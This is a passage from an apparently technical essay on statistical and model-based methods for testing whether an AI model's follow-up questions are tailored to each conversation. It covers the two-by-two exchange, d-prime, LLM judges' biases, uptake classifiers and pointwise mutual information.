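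When judges see one conversation with two questions, receptiveness no longer matters, but a better-written question may win regardless of the conversation. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found something similar with reward models that score worked solutions to maths problems. Deleting the problem generally changed the scores less than deleting half of the solution did. When they used one such model to pick the best of 16 solutions, its picks were correct 66.5% of the time on average with the problem and 66.1% without it. A judge choosing between two follow-up questions might likewise do quite well without reading the conversation. The researcher can test this by showing some judges only the two questions. If they still pick the question that belongs to the hidden conversation more than half the time, part of the main result comes from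 the questions themselves rather than their fit.

In both two-choice formats, judges must also pick an option when both fit or neither does. A result of 50% could come from either case, so a researcher who wants to know whether a question is portable also needs some ratings or yes/no answers.

### The two-by-two exchange

Receptiveness and question quality can both be large. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski attached wrong prompts to replies, the choice of wrong prompt changed the score about as much as the choice of reply did. A researcher can cancel both by taking two conversations, A and B, with their questions, a and b, and having judges rate each question in each conversation. The score for the exchange is

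$$E = \text{fit}(A,a) + \text{fit}(B,b) - \text{fit}(A,b) - \text{fit}(B,a)$$

To see why this works, suppose that each rating is a sum of four parts:

$$\text{fit}(C,q) = m + r_C + g_q + t_{C,q}$$

Here m is the average rating, r is the receptiveness of conversation C, g is the general quality of question q, and t is whatever depends on this question being in this conversation. Substituting this into E, the average appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so it vanishes. The receptiveness of A appears once with a plus, in fit(A,a), and once with a minus, in fit(A,b). The same happens to the receptiveness of B and to the quality of each question. That leaves

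$$E = t_{A,a} + t_{B,b} - t_{A,b} - t_{B,a}$$

For example, let A be the conversation with the user who credits the lane, and let a be "Did accidents also fall on streets without a lane?" The user in B has the same figures but calls them a 58% fall, then adds, "Have I got this right?" Question b is "What share of the original 12 accidents went away?" Judges might give these average ratings out of 7:

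| | Question a | Question b |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 6 | 3 |
| Conversation B | 5 | 6 |

Every question in the table starts at 3 points and gains 1 point if it is question a, which is better written, 1 point if it appears in the receptive conversation B, and 2 points if it appears in its own conversation. Being in the right conversation therefore adds the same 2 points to both questions. But moving question a lowers its rating by only 1 point, while moving question b lowers its rating by 3, so b looks much more tailored. The exchange gives the correct effect, since 6 + 6 − 3 − 5 = 4, or 2 points for each question.

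If both questions were templated, E would be zero however well written they were. If one were tailored and the other templated, E would be 2, but the total wouldn't show which one was tailored. To learn about individual questions, the researcher has to pair each one with several other questions.

The cancelling also requires the parts to add together, which they can't do near the end of a scale. If the scale in the example stopped at 5, both 6s would become 5s and E would fall from 4 to 2, even though the questions hadn't changed. The exchange also keeps everything particular to a pairing, including a telltale name or a stray topic word, so it doesn't replace near hosts.

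Judges can also do the exchange in one step, by matching two questions to the two conversations they came from. This is quick, but a judge who recognises one tailored question gets the other right by elimination, even if the other is a generic question like "What assumptions are you making?" Separate ratings avoid this, as long as no judge sees the same question or conversation twice.

Research on matching pictures to captions uses the same arithmetic. The benchmark Winoground presents two pictures and two captions made of the same words in a different order. *Where Compositionality Hides* (Anudeep and Poddar, 2026) examined the 355 Winoground items on which the model CLIP ViT-B/32 did not choose the right picture for both captions. On 213 of them (60%), the correct pairing still came out ahead in the exchange. The model had failed on these items because one picture tended to score higher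 with both captions, much as a receptive conversation would with both questions. The 60% somewhat overstates the model's ability, because a model that assigned scores at random would recover a third of its failures in this way.

The chance level also depends on the scoring rule. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, point out that random scores pass the exchange test half the time. They pass only one time in six under a stricter rule that requires each picture to prefer its own caption and each caption its own picture. On Winoground, GPT-4.1 scored 69.75% under the strict rule and 91.38% under the exchange. Rescaled so that guessing is 0 and a perfect score is 1, those results become 0.64 and 0.83, so the looser rule's higher chance level explains only part of the gain.

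### From acceptance rates to d′

In an invented example, judges answer yes or no to whether a question fits, and they accept 90% of an assistant's questions in their source conversations, 60% in near hosts and 15% in far hosts. Acceptance drops by 30 points in the near hosts and 75 in the far ones. But the size of a drop depends on how strict the judges are. Stricter judges who could tell the near hosts from the sources just as well might accept 70% in the sources and 31% in the near hosts, a drop of 39 points.

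The sensitivity index d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which psychologists use for detection tasks, separates how well judges discriminate from how readily they say yes. It assumes that each question gives the judge an impression of fit, that these impressions vary along a bell curve, and that the judge says yes whenever the impression is strong enough. Questions in their sources give stronger impressions on average than moved questions do, and d′ is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

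$$d' = z(\text{acceptance in source}) - z(\text{acceptance in host})$$

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90%, 0.25 for 60% and −1.04 for 15%. A stricter judge requires a stronger impression before saying yes, so both z values fall by the same amount and d′ doesn't change.

| | Acceptance in source | Acceptance in host | d′ | Equivalent two-choice accuracy |
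|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far hosts | 90% | 15% | 2.32 | 95% |
| Near hosts | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | 77% |
| Judges who can't tell | 90% | 90% | 0 | 50% |

The last column estimates how often the same judges would be right if they saw one question with both conversations and had to choose. They would be comparing two impressions, each with its own random error, so the error in the comparison is √2 times as large, and the expected accuracy is

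$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. Judges who matched two questions to two conversations would have four impressions to draw on. If the errors were independent, their accuracy should rise to about 99% for far hosts and 85% for near ones. An accuracy figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which format produced it.

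Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's reward models show a similar gap between related and random prompts, in a comparable unit. Replacing a reply's own prompt with a random one lowered its score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the model. With a related prompt, the drop was roughly 30% to 50% smaller for six of the seven models. For the seventh, which was also the least sensitive to random prompts, the drop was nearly the same as with a random prompt.

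An overall d′ can also obscure a mixture of templated and tailored questions. Acceptance of 60% in near hosts could mean that three in five judges accept every question, or that all judges accept the same 60% of questions and reject the rest. In the second case, most of the assistant's questions are templated and the others are tailored. The researcher needs several judgements of each question to distinguish the two cases.

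### How much a thousand judgements are worth

Imagine that 200 questions each get five judgements in near hosts. That makes 1,000 judgements, but they aren't 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, because judges who look at the same question tend to agree. The standard correction is

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{nk}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where n is the number of questions, k the number of judgements per question, and ρ the correlation between two judgements of the same question. If ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 judgements are worth 1,000 ÷ 2.2, or about 455 independent ones. The 95% margin of error on an acceptance rate of 60% is then about 4.5 percentage points, where a naive calculation gives 3. With a similar correction for the source conversations, the near-host d′ of 1.03 has a margin of roughly 0.2.

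More judgements of the same questions soon add little. Ten per question would raise the effective number only to about 540, and no number of judges could raise it above 667. A thousand different questions with one judgement each would give an effective number of 1,000, but the researcher could not then estimate ρ.

That would lose useful information, because ρ helps answer the question about mixtures. If ρ were 0, all the questions would be equally acceptable in near hosts, and if ρ were 1, each question would get either five acceptances or none. When ρ is 0.3 and average acceptance is 60%, the questions' underlying acceptance rates have a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, so some questions fit almost anywhere and others seldom fit. Five judgements are still far too few to classify a single question, because if three of five judges accept it, the 95% interval for its true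 acceptance rate runs from about 15% to 95%.

#### Testing against chance

A permutation test estimates how often a result at least as large as the observed one would arise if it made no difference which conversation a question came from. In that case, the labels "source" and "host" would be interchangeable within each pair of conversations. Swapping them reverses the sign of E for that pair, so the researcher repeatedly flips the signs of randomly chosen pairs and counts how often the new total is at least as large as the observed one.

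With very few pairs, one can do this by hand. If five exchanges give E values of 4, 3, 2, 2 and −1, the total is 10. Only two of the 32 ways to assign signs to these numbers give a total of 10 or more: the actual one and the one where all five are positive. The p-value is therefore 2/32, or about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. It is important to flip whole pairs, because flipping individual judgements would treat five opinions about one question as five separate questions and make the result look more certain than it is.

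#### Questions and judges are both samples

The correction for repeated questions doesn't account for differences between judges. Suppose the same five people judge all 200 questions, and their acceptance rates in near hosts are 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The average is 60%, but as an estimate of what similar people would accept, it has a margin of error of about 20 points. Fifty judges who each saw 20 questions would provide the same 1,000 judgements and a much better estimate. Comparing source and host for the same judge removes some of this variation, since a lenient judge is lenient in both, but judges also differ in how well they distinguish questions that fit from those that don't.

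A crossed bootstrap takes both kinds of variation into account. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used one to compare versions of a reward model, each trained five times from different random starting points. They resampled the prompts and, separately, the five training runs, both with replacement, then recalculated the result, and repeated this 2,000 times. For a transplant, the researcher would resample questions and judges in the same way, and also conversations if one conversation contains several questions. With only five judges, even this is rough, because every resample is drawn from the same five people.

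### Language models as judges

Thousands of human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers use language models as judges instead. These model judges can be very consistent when the setup is fixed. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Subasic, Levert and colleagues ran the same judging prompts five times with almost no randomness in the models' output. The runs agreed at 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure similar to Krippendorff's alpha.

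The researchers then reworded the prompts and had human annotators check that the meaning stayed the same. For one yes/no prompt, which asked whether a reply in a conversation was specific, agreement across five wordings fell to an average of 0.39, ranging from 0.23 for Llama 3.3 to 0.55 for GPT-4o. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions agreed at 0.80, although that figure covers a range of tasks and their Krippendorff's alpha was lower, at 0.63. Meena's crowd workers, who all had the same instructions, agreed at only 0.30 on specificity, so people don't always agree better than models.

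On yes/no tasks in general, Subasic and colleagues found that the original wording gave the same answer as the majority of the five wordings 94.7% of the time. This is compatible with the low kappa if most replies get the same answer under every wording and the disagreements fall on a contested minority. Near hosts are meant to produce contested cases, so a researcher should write several wordings in advance, report the result for each, and take the majority answer. Subasic and colleagues also tested a rule that discards items on which fewer than half of the wordings agree, and this matched human scores best. In a transplant, that rule could remove many of the questions that reasonable judges find hard to place, and so exaggerate the difference between source and host.

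Randomness matters as well as wording. When Subasic and colleagues set the models' temperature to 0.7, a common level of randomness, agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt fell from 0.89 to 0.39. Researchers can lower the temperature or average several runs. But repeated runs of one model are not extra judges, so they don't reduce the uncertainty about how other models would score.

#### Order effects

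Model judges asked to compare two options often choose differently when the options are swapped. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, compare pairs of chatbot answers that differed mainly in where an advertisement appeared. The models could choose either answer or call a tie. When the researchers swapped the two answers, the models failed to choose the same text as before 31.4% of the time on average, and the most consistent model failed 24.4% of the time. Agreement between models was also low, with a kappa of about 0.4.

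These figures probably overstate how much order matters for transplants. The position of an advertisement is a small difference and a matter of taste, and the researchers counted a change from a tie to a preference as an error. Order should matter much less when a question about road accidents appears next to a conversation about job offers. Transplants into near hosts may be more like the advertising task.

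If the researcher always puts the source first, order effects can make templated questions look tailored. Suppose a judge picks the first option on 30% of trials without considering either. With a fully templated assistant, this judge would be right by luck on half of the other trials and score 65% instead of 50%. Putting the source first on exactly half the trials brings the score back to 50%. But it also lowers the score for tailored questions. A judge who would otherwise be right 95% of the time now scores about 82%, because the careless choices are right only half the time. The best practice is to show the model every pair in both orders, average the two answers, and report how often they conflict.

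#### Judges that answer from their own knowledge

A model judge that knows a lot about road safety may assess whether a question suits the topic instead of whether it fits what this user said. For example, a judge that knows the usual objection to before-and-after comparisons might accept the question about other streets even for the user who relies on the kerb and has already said that one year proves little.

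Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, found a similar failure in a simpler task, where model judges had to mark an answer as correct or incorrect according to an answer key. The researchers replaced the key with a wrong answer and tested all four combinations of original and replaced keys with original and replaced answers, the same two-by-two layout as the exchange. Judges should have accepted any answer that matched the key they were given. With random replacements in a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Judges made the most mistakes when the answer matched the false key, which they often rejected.

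Newer models did much better. GPT-5 lost less than 3 points on every set of questions, and a version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering lost 14 points on the science questions, compared with 49 for the version that doesn't. Changing the instructions helped less than using a better model. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the key reduced its loss on the science questions from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66. The strongest models of late 2026 may hardly have this weakness, but marking an answer against a short key is much easier than following a user's argument.

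The corresponding check for a transplant is to include some conversations in which the user's reasoning differs from what a well-informed judge would expect. For example, the user might explain that accidents on all the neighbouring streets stayed the same. The question about other streets is sensible in general but redundant here, and a judge who still accepts it isn't reading closely.

#### Agreement with people, and with other models

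Researchers often defend a model judge by showing that it agrees with people. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what this does and doesn't guarantee. The paper studies how answers change when a user asks a model to respond in a role, such as a data scientist. Its main judge, a version of Qwen3.5, agreed with three human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.60 to 0.70 compared with 0.62 among the humans.

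The researchers then had judges from the Gemini, GPT and Claude families rescore 200 pairs of answers. Three of the measured effects kept their direction, but two changed sign depending on the judge. One of these was the effect on factual correctness, where the main judge had agreed well with people. A judge can agree with people about most individual items and still slightly favour one condition, which matters when the differences between conditions are small. So researchers should use judges from several model families, preferably not only the family of the assistant they are testing, and check that the difference between source and host has the same direction with each judge. People should also judge a random subset in both places, so that researchers can compare the drop from source to host in human and model judgements, as well as their overall agreement. Human judgements are also useful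 because model judges may favour questions that merely quote the user.

### Planted mismatches

If judges accept an assistant's questions as readily in similar conversations as in the original ones, the researcher still has to check that the judges can tell when a question doesn't fit. One way is to include questions moved into conversations where they clearly don't fit, and see whether the judges reject them.

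People are worse at noticing mismatches than one might think. Before their experiment, Galantucci and Roberts described a crossed conversation to 20 students and professors, all of whom expected the other person to notice. Across the two studies, 13 of 34 students didn't notice. The messages usually contained evidence of the crossing, such as a sudden mention of a famous person who wasn't in the cartoon. Four new judges, who had the experiment explained to them before sorting transcripts into crossed and uncrossed, missed only 5 of the 40 crossed ones. Unlike a judge looking for mismatches, a conversation partner may explain away an odd message or be too polite to query it. So a lack of user complaints about generic questions is weak evidence that an assistant's questions are tailored, and judges need to know what they are looking for.

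Inattention can also hide real tailoring. If half of the judges click "yes" without reading, the invented acceptance rates from before become 95% in the source, 57.5% in far hosts and 80% in near hosts, and the near-host d′ falls from 1.03 to 0.80. Anyone who saw only the near-host results might conclude that the assistant's questions were more portable than they are. The planted mismatches would reveal the inattention, because the judges as a group would accept at least half of them.

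If judges catch all of 20 planted mismatches, their true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If they catch all of 50, the limit falls to about 6%. The researcher should also plant some questions that clearly fit, because otherwise a judge who rejects everything will appear perfectly attentive.

Above all, the planted items should be as hard as the real ones, because judges who catch far mismatches may still miss near ones. For near hosts, the planted mismatches should share the host's topic and figures but not fit its reasoning. The human tutors' questions with agreed anchors are useful for this. Before collecting any data, the researcher should also decide how many planted items a judge may miss, because choosing the cutoff afterwards would make it easy to keep the judges who give the preferred result.

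## Automating the match between question and conversation

A researcher can also run a transplant without human or model judges. One way is to train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to distinguish the true reply to a remark from a reply to some other remark. Another is to use a language model to calculate how much more probable a question is in its own conversation than in others.

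### Telling a true reply from a random one

The best-known classifier of this kind came from research on schoolteachers. In *Measuring Conversational Uptake*, Demszky, Liu and colleagues (2021) set out to measure uptake, or building on what the other person has just said. If a student says "I added 30 to 70", a teacher might show uptake by asking "Where did the 70 come from?" Uptake is broader than tailoring because it also includes repeating or acknowledging the student's words.

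To check their measure, the researchers collected expert labels for 2,246 exchanges, each a student's remark and the teacher's reply, from transcripts of fourth- and fifth-grade maths lessons in the United States. They left out student remarks of fewer than five words, since a bare "yes" gives a teacher little to build on. Three raters with experience of teaching and classroom observation labelled each exchange low, middle or high, depending on how clearly the teacher followed what the student was trying to say. The raters had completed quizzes and several pilot rounds, but their agreement was still modest (Fleiss' kappa of 0.286).

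The researchers didn't need these labels to train the classifier. They started from BERT, a small language model from 2018, and trained it on 259,000 real exchanges from classrooms, online tutoring and telephone conversations. For each remark, they also drew three random replies from the same collection, and they trained BERT to estimate the probability that a given reply was the real one.

To see why this penalises generic replies, let p(t|s) be the probability of reply t after remark s, and p(t) its probability after a remark chosen at random. If true and random pairs are equally common, the best possible estimate is

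$$P(\text{true} \mid t, s) = \frac{p(t \mid s)}{p(t \mid s) + p(t)}$$

A teacher is about as likely to say "Okay" after one remark as after another, so the estimate for that reply is about 0.5. The estimate is 0.9 for a reply that is nine times as likely after the remark it answers as after a random one.

### The divergence formula

Demszky and colleagues define uptake with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. Here the distributions are the replies that follow a particular remark and replies drawn at random. The version for a single reply is

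$$\text{pJSD}(t, s) = \log 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \log P(\text{true} \mid t, s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E} \log\bigl(1 - P(\text{true} \mid T', s)\bigr)$$

where s is the student's remark, t is the teacher's actual reply, T′ is a random reply from elsewhere, and P(true | ·, s) is the classifier's probability that a reply is the true one. The symbol E means an average over many random replies, and the logarithms are natural.

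Suppose the classifier gives the true reply a probability of 0.9 and random replies 0.1. Both logarithms are then log 0.9 ≈ −0.105, so the score is 0.693 − 0.105 ≈ 0.59. If the classifier gives every reply 0.5, both logarithms are log 0.5 and the score is 0.

The formula Demszky and colleagues printed has a minus sign in front of both halves, which can't be right. By definition, the Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two, m(t) = ½p(t|s) + ½p(t):

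$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{true}} \log \frac{p(t \mid s)}{m(t)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}} \log \frac{p(t)}{m(t)}$$

The fraction on the left equals 2P(true | t, s), and the one on the right equals 2(1 − P(true | t, s)). Taking the 2s out of the logarithms gives log 2, and the remaining terms keep their plus signs. With the printed signs, the good classifier above would score 0.80 and the guessing one 1.39, but the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69.

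The slip doesn't affect the published results, because the researchers used the classifier's probability for the true reply as their score. But this shortcut ignores the random replies. If the classifier gave 0.9 to the true reply but also 0.7 to random replies to the same remark, the full formula would fall from 0.59 to 0.04, while the shortcut would stay at 0.9. The full formula corrects for remarks after which almost any reply seems to fit. It also assumes that true and random replies are equally common. A classifier trained on three random replies for each true one, with no correction, will output 0.25 when it can't tell them apart, and pure guessing will no longer score zero.

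### A small margin over repetition

The classifier's scores had a correlation of 0.540 with the experts' labels, where 1 would be a perfect match in ranking. Demszky and colleagues compared this with a much simpler measure, the share of the student's words that the teacher repeated, ignoring common words such as "the". Its correlation with the labels was 0.523. The researchers report the difference as highly significant, but they describe a t-test across 1,000 resamples of the data, and with enough resamples such a test can make almost any difference significant.

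The number of words the teacher repeated therefore predicts the labels nearly as well as the classifier does. A high score from the classifier is weak evidence of anything beyond repetition, and a question tailored only on the surface might well earn one. Noisy labels don't fully explain the classifier's small advantage over word counts. BERT trained directly on the experts' labels reached 0.618 on exchanges it had not seen, so the labels contained information about uptake that training on random replies had missed.

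Two measures with similar correlations can still make different mistakes. When a student said "oh, i see it. i see it." and the teacher moved on to another fraction, telling the class to "see if you see" it, the word count was high and the classifier's score was middling, although the experts saw little uptake. The classifier also did better than the word count when a student said they knew that eight was a composite number and the teacher asked how they knew. Among 67 exchanges where the two measures differed most, such requests to elaborate were much more common where the classifier was closer to the experts. On telephone conversations, the classifier also gave higher scores than the word count to answers, reformulations and acknowledgements. The scores for acknowledgements are weaker evidence that it detects tailoring, since "uh-huh" can follow almost any statement.

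Both measures can underrate a reply that shows understanding without reusing the speaker's words. This failure matters more for tailored questions, because a good question about someone's reasoning often shows understanding in the same way. In one exchange, a student told the teacher, "you put a one instead of a two", and the teacher agreed and thanked the student for the correction. The experts rated this as high uptake, but it scored in the lowest quarter on both measures.

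### Links with the quality of teaching

Demszky and colleagues then used three collections of conversations to check whether lessons with higher scores were better. The table shows how many standard deviations each outcome rises when a measure rises by one standard deviation, adjusted for the number of exchanges.

| Conversations | Outcome | Classifier | Repeated words |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,600 maths lessons | Use of students' contributions | 0.101 | 0.113 |
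| | Quality of maths instruction | 0.091 | 0.121 |
| 338 practice sessions with simulated students | Quality of feedback | 0.127 | 0.123 |
| 4,604 online tutoring sessions | Student satisfaction | 0.069 | 0.008 (not significant) |
| | Tutor manager's rating | 0.063 | 0.021 (not significant) |

All the links are small, each accounting for less than 2% of the variation in an outcome. In the classrooms and practice sessions, counting words did about as well as the classifier or better. Only the classifier had a significant link in online tutoring, which is the closest of the three to a conversation with an AI assistant because it is written and one-to-one. The researchers suggest that repeating a student's words helps a whole class hear them but adds little in a private chat, where both people can read the messages. In one of their examples, a tutor answered several remarks with "great answer!"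 or "great try!", and the conversation scored low on both the classifier and student satisfaction. These results are the best evidence that the classifier measures more than repetition.

*The NCTE Transcripts* (2022) later linked uptake to test results. For this study, Demszky and Hill trained a newer model directly on the expert labels rather than reusing the earlier one. Each additional high-uptake reply per seven and a half minutes was associated with a rise of 0.12 standard deviations in the teacher's value-added score, an estimate of how much a teacher contributes to students' test performance. Demszky and Hill note that other factors could explain the link, such as better maths tasks that prompt both better discussion and more learning.

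The original classifier is now easy to apply because Wang and Demszky (2024) included it in a free software package, described in *An Open-Source Library for Education Conversation Data*. They warn that many of the package's models were trained on elementary and middle school maths and may not work elsewhere. A researcher studying conversations about cycle lanes or job offers would need to retrain the classifier on such conversations.

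Even within school maths, automated uptake scores can differ a great deal from people's impressions. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared a tutor built on GPT-4 with human tutors on 210 maths problems. People with teaching experience read the opening turns of both conversations and chose the more engaging tutor, without knowing that either was a machine. The AI tutor scored significantly higher on uptake, by 0.20 standard deviations, but the differences in uptake correlated only 0.06 with people's choices.

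The researchers excluded each tutor's first message from the uptake score because it had no earlier remark to take up, which may explain part of the mismatch. Raters clearly preferred the AI tutor when it opened by saying how far the student's solution was correct, and preferred the human when the AI tutor ignored that solution and started afresh. The uptake score therefore didn't cover the turn where the AI tutor most obviously did or didn't respond to the student's work.

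### How much more probable a question is in its own conversation

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, based on everything before it. Multiplying the probabilities of the words in a question gives the probability of the whole question, although researchers usually add their logarithms instead because the products are tiny. The sum, called the log-probability, is a poor measure on its own of how well a question fits a conversation, because a short, common question such as "What assumptions are you making?" is fairly probable in almost any conversation.

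Developers of chatbots met this problem early. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) notes that "I don't know" is a probable reply to most questions, but that someone who saw only the reply could hardly guess the question. It proposed choosing replies by mutual information, which measures how much two things reveal about each other. For a single conversation c and question q, the corresponding score is the pointwise mutual information:

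$$\text{PMI}(c; q) = \log \frac{p(q \mid c)}{p(q)} = \log p(q \mid c) - \log p(q)$$

The probability p(q) is how likely the question is when one doesn't know which conversation it belongs to. That is the average of p(q|c′) over all conversations c′, so the score compares the question's probability in its own conversation with its average probability across conversations. Averaging the score over many conversations and the questions asked in them gives the mutual information between the two:

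$$I(C; Q) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(q \mid c)}{p(q)}\right]$$

This average is zero only if the questions don't depend on the conversations at all. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) uses the same average to describe how strongly a model's responses depend on its prompts. The average is also capped for assistants with few questions. One that asks only eight stock questions can't exceed log 8, or 2.08, however carefully it chooses among them.

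The classifier estimates the same quantity in another way. If its probabilities are ideal, the odds P(true) ÷ (1 − P(true)) equal p(t|s) ÷ p(t), so the logarithm of the odds is the pointwise mutual information. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0, and 0.9 gives log 9, or about 2.2.

In an invented example, a researcher calculates how often, per million tries, an assistant would ask each question in the cycle-lane conversation and in three others:

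| Question | Own conversation | Job offers | Choosing a university | Cycle lanes and shops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did accidents also fall on streets without a lane?" | 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| "What assumptions are you making?" | 20,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The templated question is 20 times as probable as the tailored one in the cycle-lane conversation, so raw probability would rank them in the wrong order. The tailored question averages 34 in the other conversations, so it scores log(1,000 ÷ 34), or 3.4. The templated question averages 23,333 and scores −0.2.

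Some methods average the logarithms instead of the probabilities. The tailored question then scores 5.4 and the templated one 0. *CLUB* (2020) shows that this version, averaged over many questions, gives an upper bound on mutual information. The average of the probabilities' logarithms is never larger than the logarithm of their average, so the researcher subtracts too small a number. This version is also sensitive to conversations where the question would be absurd. If the tailored question's probability in the conversation about job offers fell from one in a million to one in a billion, its score would rise from 5.4 to 7.7, although the question would be no more tailored. Averaging the probabilities first would leave the score at 3.4.

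The score also depends on whether the average includes the question's own conversation. According to *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019), leaving it out gives an upper bound and including it gives a lower bound. Including it lowers the tailored question's score to 1.3. With four conversations, no question could score above log 4, or 1.39, because the average is always at least a quarter of the question's probability given its own conversation. More generally, such estimates are loose when the true value is larger than the logarithm of the number of alternatives (*Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning*, 2021). Scores computed with 10 hosts therefore can't be compared with scores computed with 1,000.

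With only two conversations, the two-by-two exchange avoids estimating p(q), each question's overall probability. If the four ratings are log-probabilities, p(q) cancels, leaving the pointwise mutual information of the two original pairings minus that of the two swapped ones.

### When topic words dominate

A few topic words can account for most of the difference in score between a question's own conversation and a random one, so "How do cycle lanes affect local shops?" will score well when tested against random conversations. *Human-like informative conversations* (2021) illustrates the problem with a reply that draws on both a conversation and a new text about the same subject. Words that could have come from either source, such as "Shakespeare", had high pointwise mutual information, so the score couldn't show which one the reply depended on.

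High accuracy at telling true replies from random ones can be misleading. *PMIScore* (Guo, Huang and Kong, 2026) trained a small network on top of existing language models to estimate pointwise mutual information in everyday conversations. Most of the wrong replies came from other conversations, and a few came from elsewhere in the same one. With the strongest model, the true reply scored higher than a wrong one 95% of the time in English, but the scores' correlation with people's relevance ratings was only 0.47. Training still improved on asking the same model directly for a score, which gave 80% and 0.17.

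Guo and colleagues also write that a reply that only copies the context would score low because it adds no new information. That doesn't follow from their formula, which measures dependence, not novelty. If an assistant sometimes quotes its users, a question that quotes this user is much more probable in this conversation than in others and will score high.

One way to keep the classifier from relying on topic words is to pair each question with other conversations on similar topics. These conversations should also match the original on assistant and turn position, or the classifier may learn to recognise a writing style or an opening turn.

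Another remedy is to subtract the topic. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, did this for peer reviews with a measure called GEM. It scores a review x by how much it helps a language model predict y, another reviewer's comments on the same paper:

$$\text{GEM}(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y)$$

The comparison here is with the probability of y when the model hasn't seen x, not with an average over other papers. To stop a shared writing style from raising the score, Xu and colleagues first had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews in a standard form. A second version, GEM-S, also gives the model a summary z of the paper, such as its abstract, in both terms:

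$$\text{GEM-S}(x, y, z) = \log p(y \mid x, z) - \log p(y \mid z)$$

A review now gets no credit for information the model could have got from the abstract. On about 180 student reviews of class projects, the correlation with an instructor's grades was 0.30 with neither correction, 0.43 with the rewriting, and 0.48 with both. GPT-4o as a direct judge did slightly better, at 0.54, but its scores were easier to inflate. Replacing real reviews with fictitious ones that a model had written from the abstract alone raised GPT-4o's scores by 0.72 standard deviations, but lowered GEM's by 0.19 and GEM-S's by 0.57. Adding the same meaningless sentences to every review also raised GPT-4o's scores but not those of GEM or GEM-S.

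The equivalent for a follow-up question is to compare its log-probability given the whole conversation with its log-probability given only a summary. If the summary says that the user is discussing whether a cycle lane made a street safer, the question about local shops should be only slightly more probable given the full conversation. If the summary also includes the fall from 12 to 7 accidents, quoting it should add little to the difference. The remaining difference would come closer to measuring how much the question depends on the user's reasoning. But a good model might predict the usual reasoning from the summary, and then even the question about streets without a lane would show little difference.

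The choice of summary can change whether models or human reviewers score higher. With GEM, and with GEM-S using only the abstract, several large models scored above human reviewers. When Xu and colleagues added the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors had stated, human reviewers scored highest. The researchers suggest that the models had earned much of their score by repeating points the authors had already made. A researcher should therefore settle what the summary will contain before scoring any questions, and report results for more than one level of detail.

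Seeing which words produce a score can also help. *Rethinking Personalization in Large Language Models at the Token Level* (2026) compares the probability of each word or word fragment in a response with and without the user's personal information in the prompt. A researcher could make the same comparison with and without the user's argument. For the surface-tailored question, most of the difference should come from "You said accidents fell after the lane opened", and little from "what assumptions are you making?"

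### When a model scores its own questions

The researcher also has to choose which model supplies the probabilities. If it is the assistant itself, p(q|c) is the actual probability that it would ask the question in that conversation. This is the right number for testing whether the assistant's questions depend on the conversation, and the bounds on mutual information rely on it. But the test counts every kind of dependence, including superficial ones such as asking "What's your gut feeling?" whenever a user writes in lower case.

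A different model gives credit only for connections it can predict, so it will often underrate apt but unexpected questions. For example, a human tutor might ask whether the police changed how they record accidents that year. A model that would never generate that question may give it a tiny probability in every conversation, and the small differences between those probabilities may be mostly noise.

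Using the assistant's own model to compare the assistant with human tutors is even riskier, because that model probably predicts the assistant's questions better than the tutors'. Xu and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in GEM, which might unfairly rank GPT-4o first if all the reviews it uses for comparison came from GPT-4o. They found that Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters ranked reviewers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, but two models from one family could easily share a bias.

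Model judges that vote directly can show a similar preference. When Pal Chowdhury and colleagues asked GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 to compare the AI tutor with the human ones, all three overwhelmingly favoured the AI tutor on engagement, empathy, guidance and conciseness. People also favoured the AI tutor, but much less strongly, and their preference on engagement was not statistically significant. None of the three models had the same name as the GPT-4 version behind the tutor, so choosing a different model as the judge does not rule out a shared preference. A better check is whether the judge can recognise where the human tutors' control questions came from.

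## Comparing an assistant's questions across unrelated conversations

If an assistant asks "What assumptions are you making?" in separate conversations about a cycle lane, a job offer and a sick houseplant, the repetition is evidence of a template. A researcher can detect this repetition without judging whether the question fits each conversation. The researcher collects one question from each of many unrelated conversations, all with the same assistant under the same instructions, and measures how alike the questions are. They take only one per conversation because several questions about the same houseplant would resemble each other anyway.

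### Masking topic words

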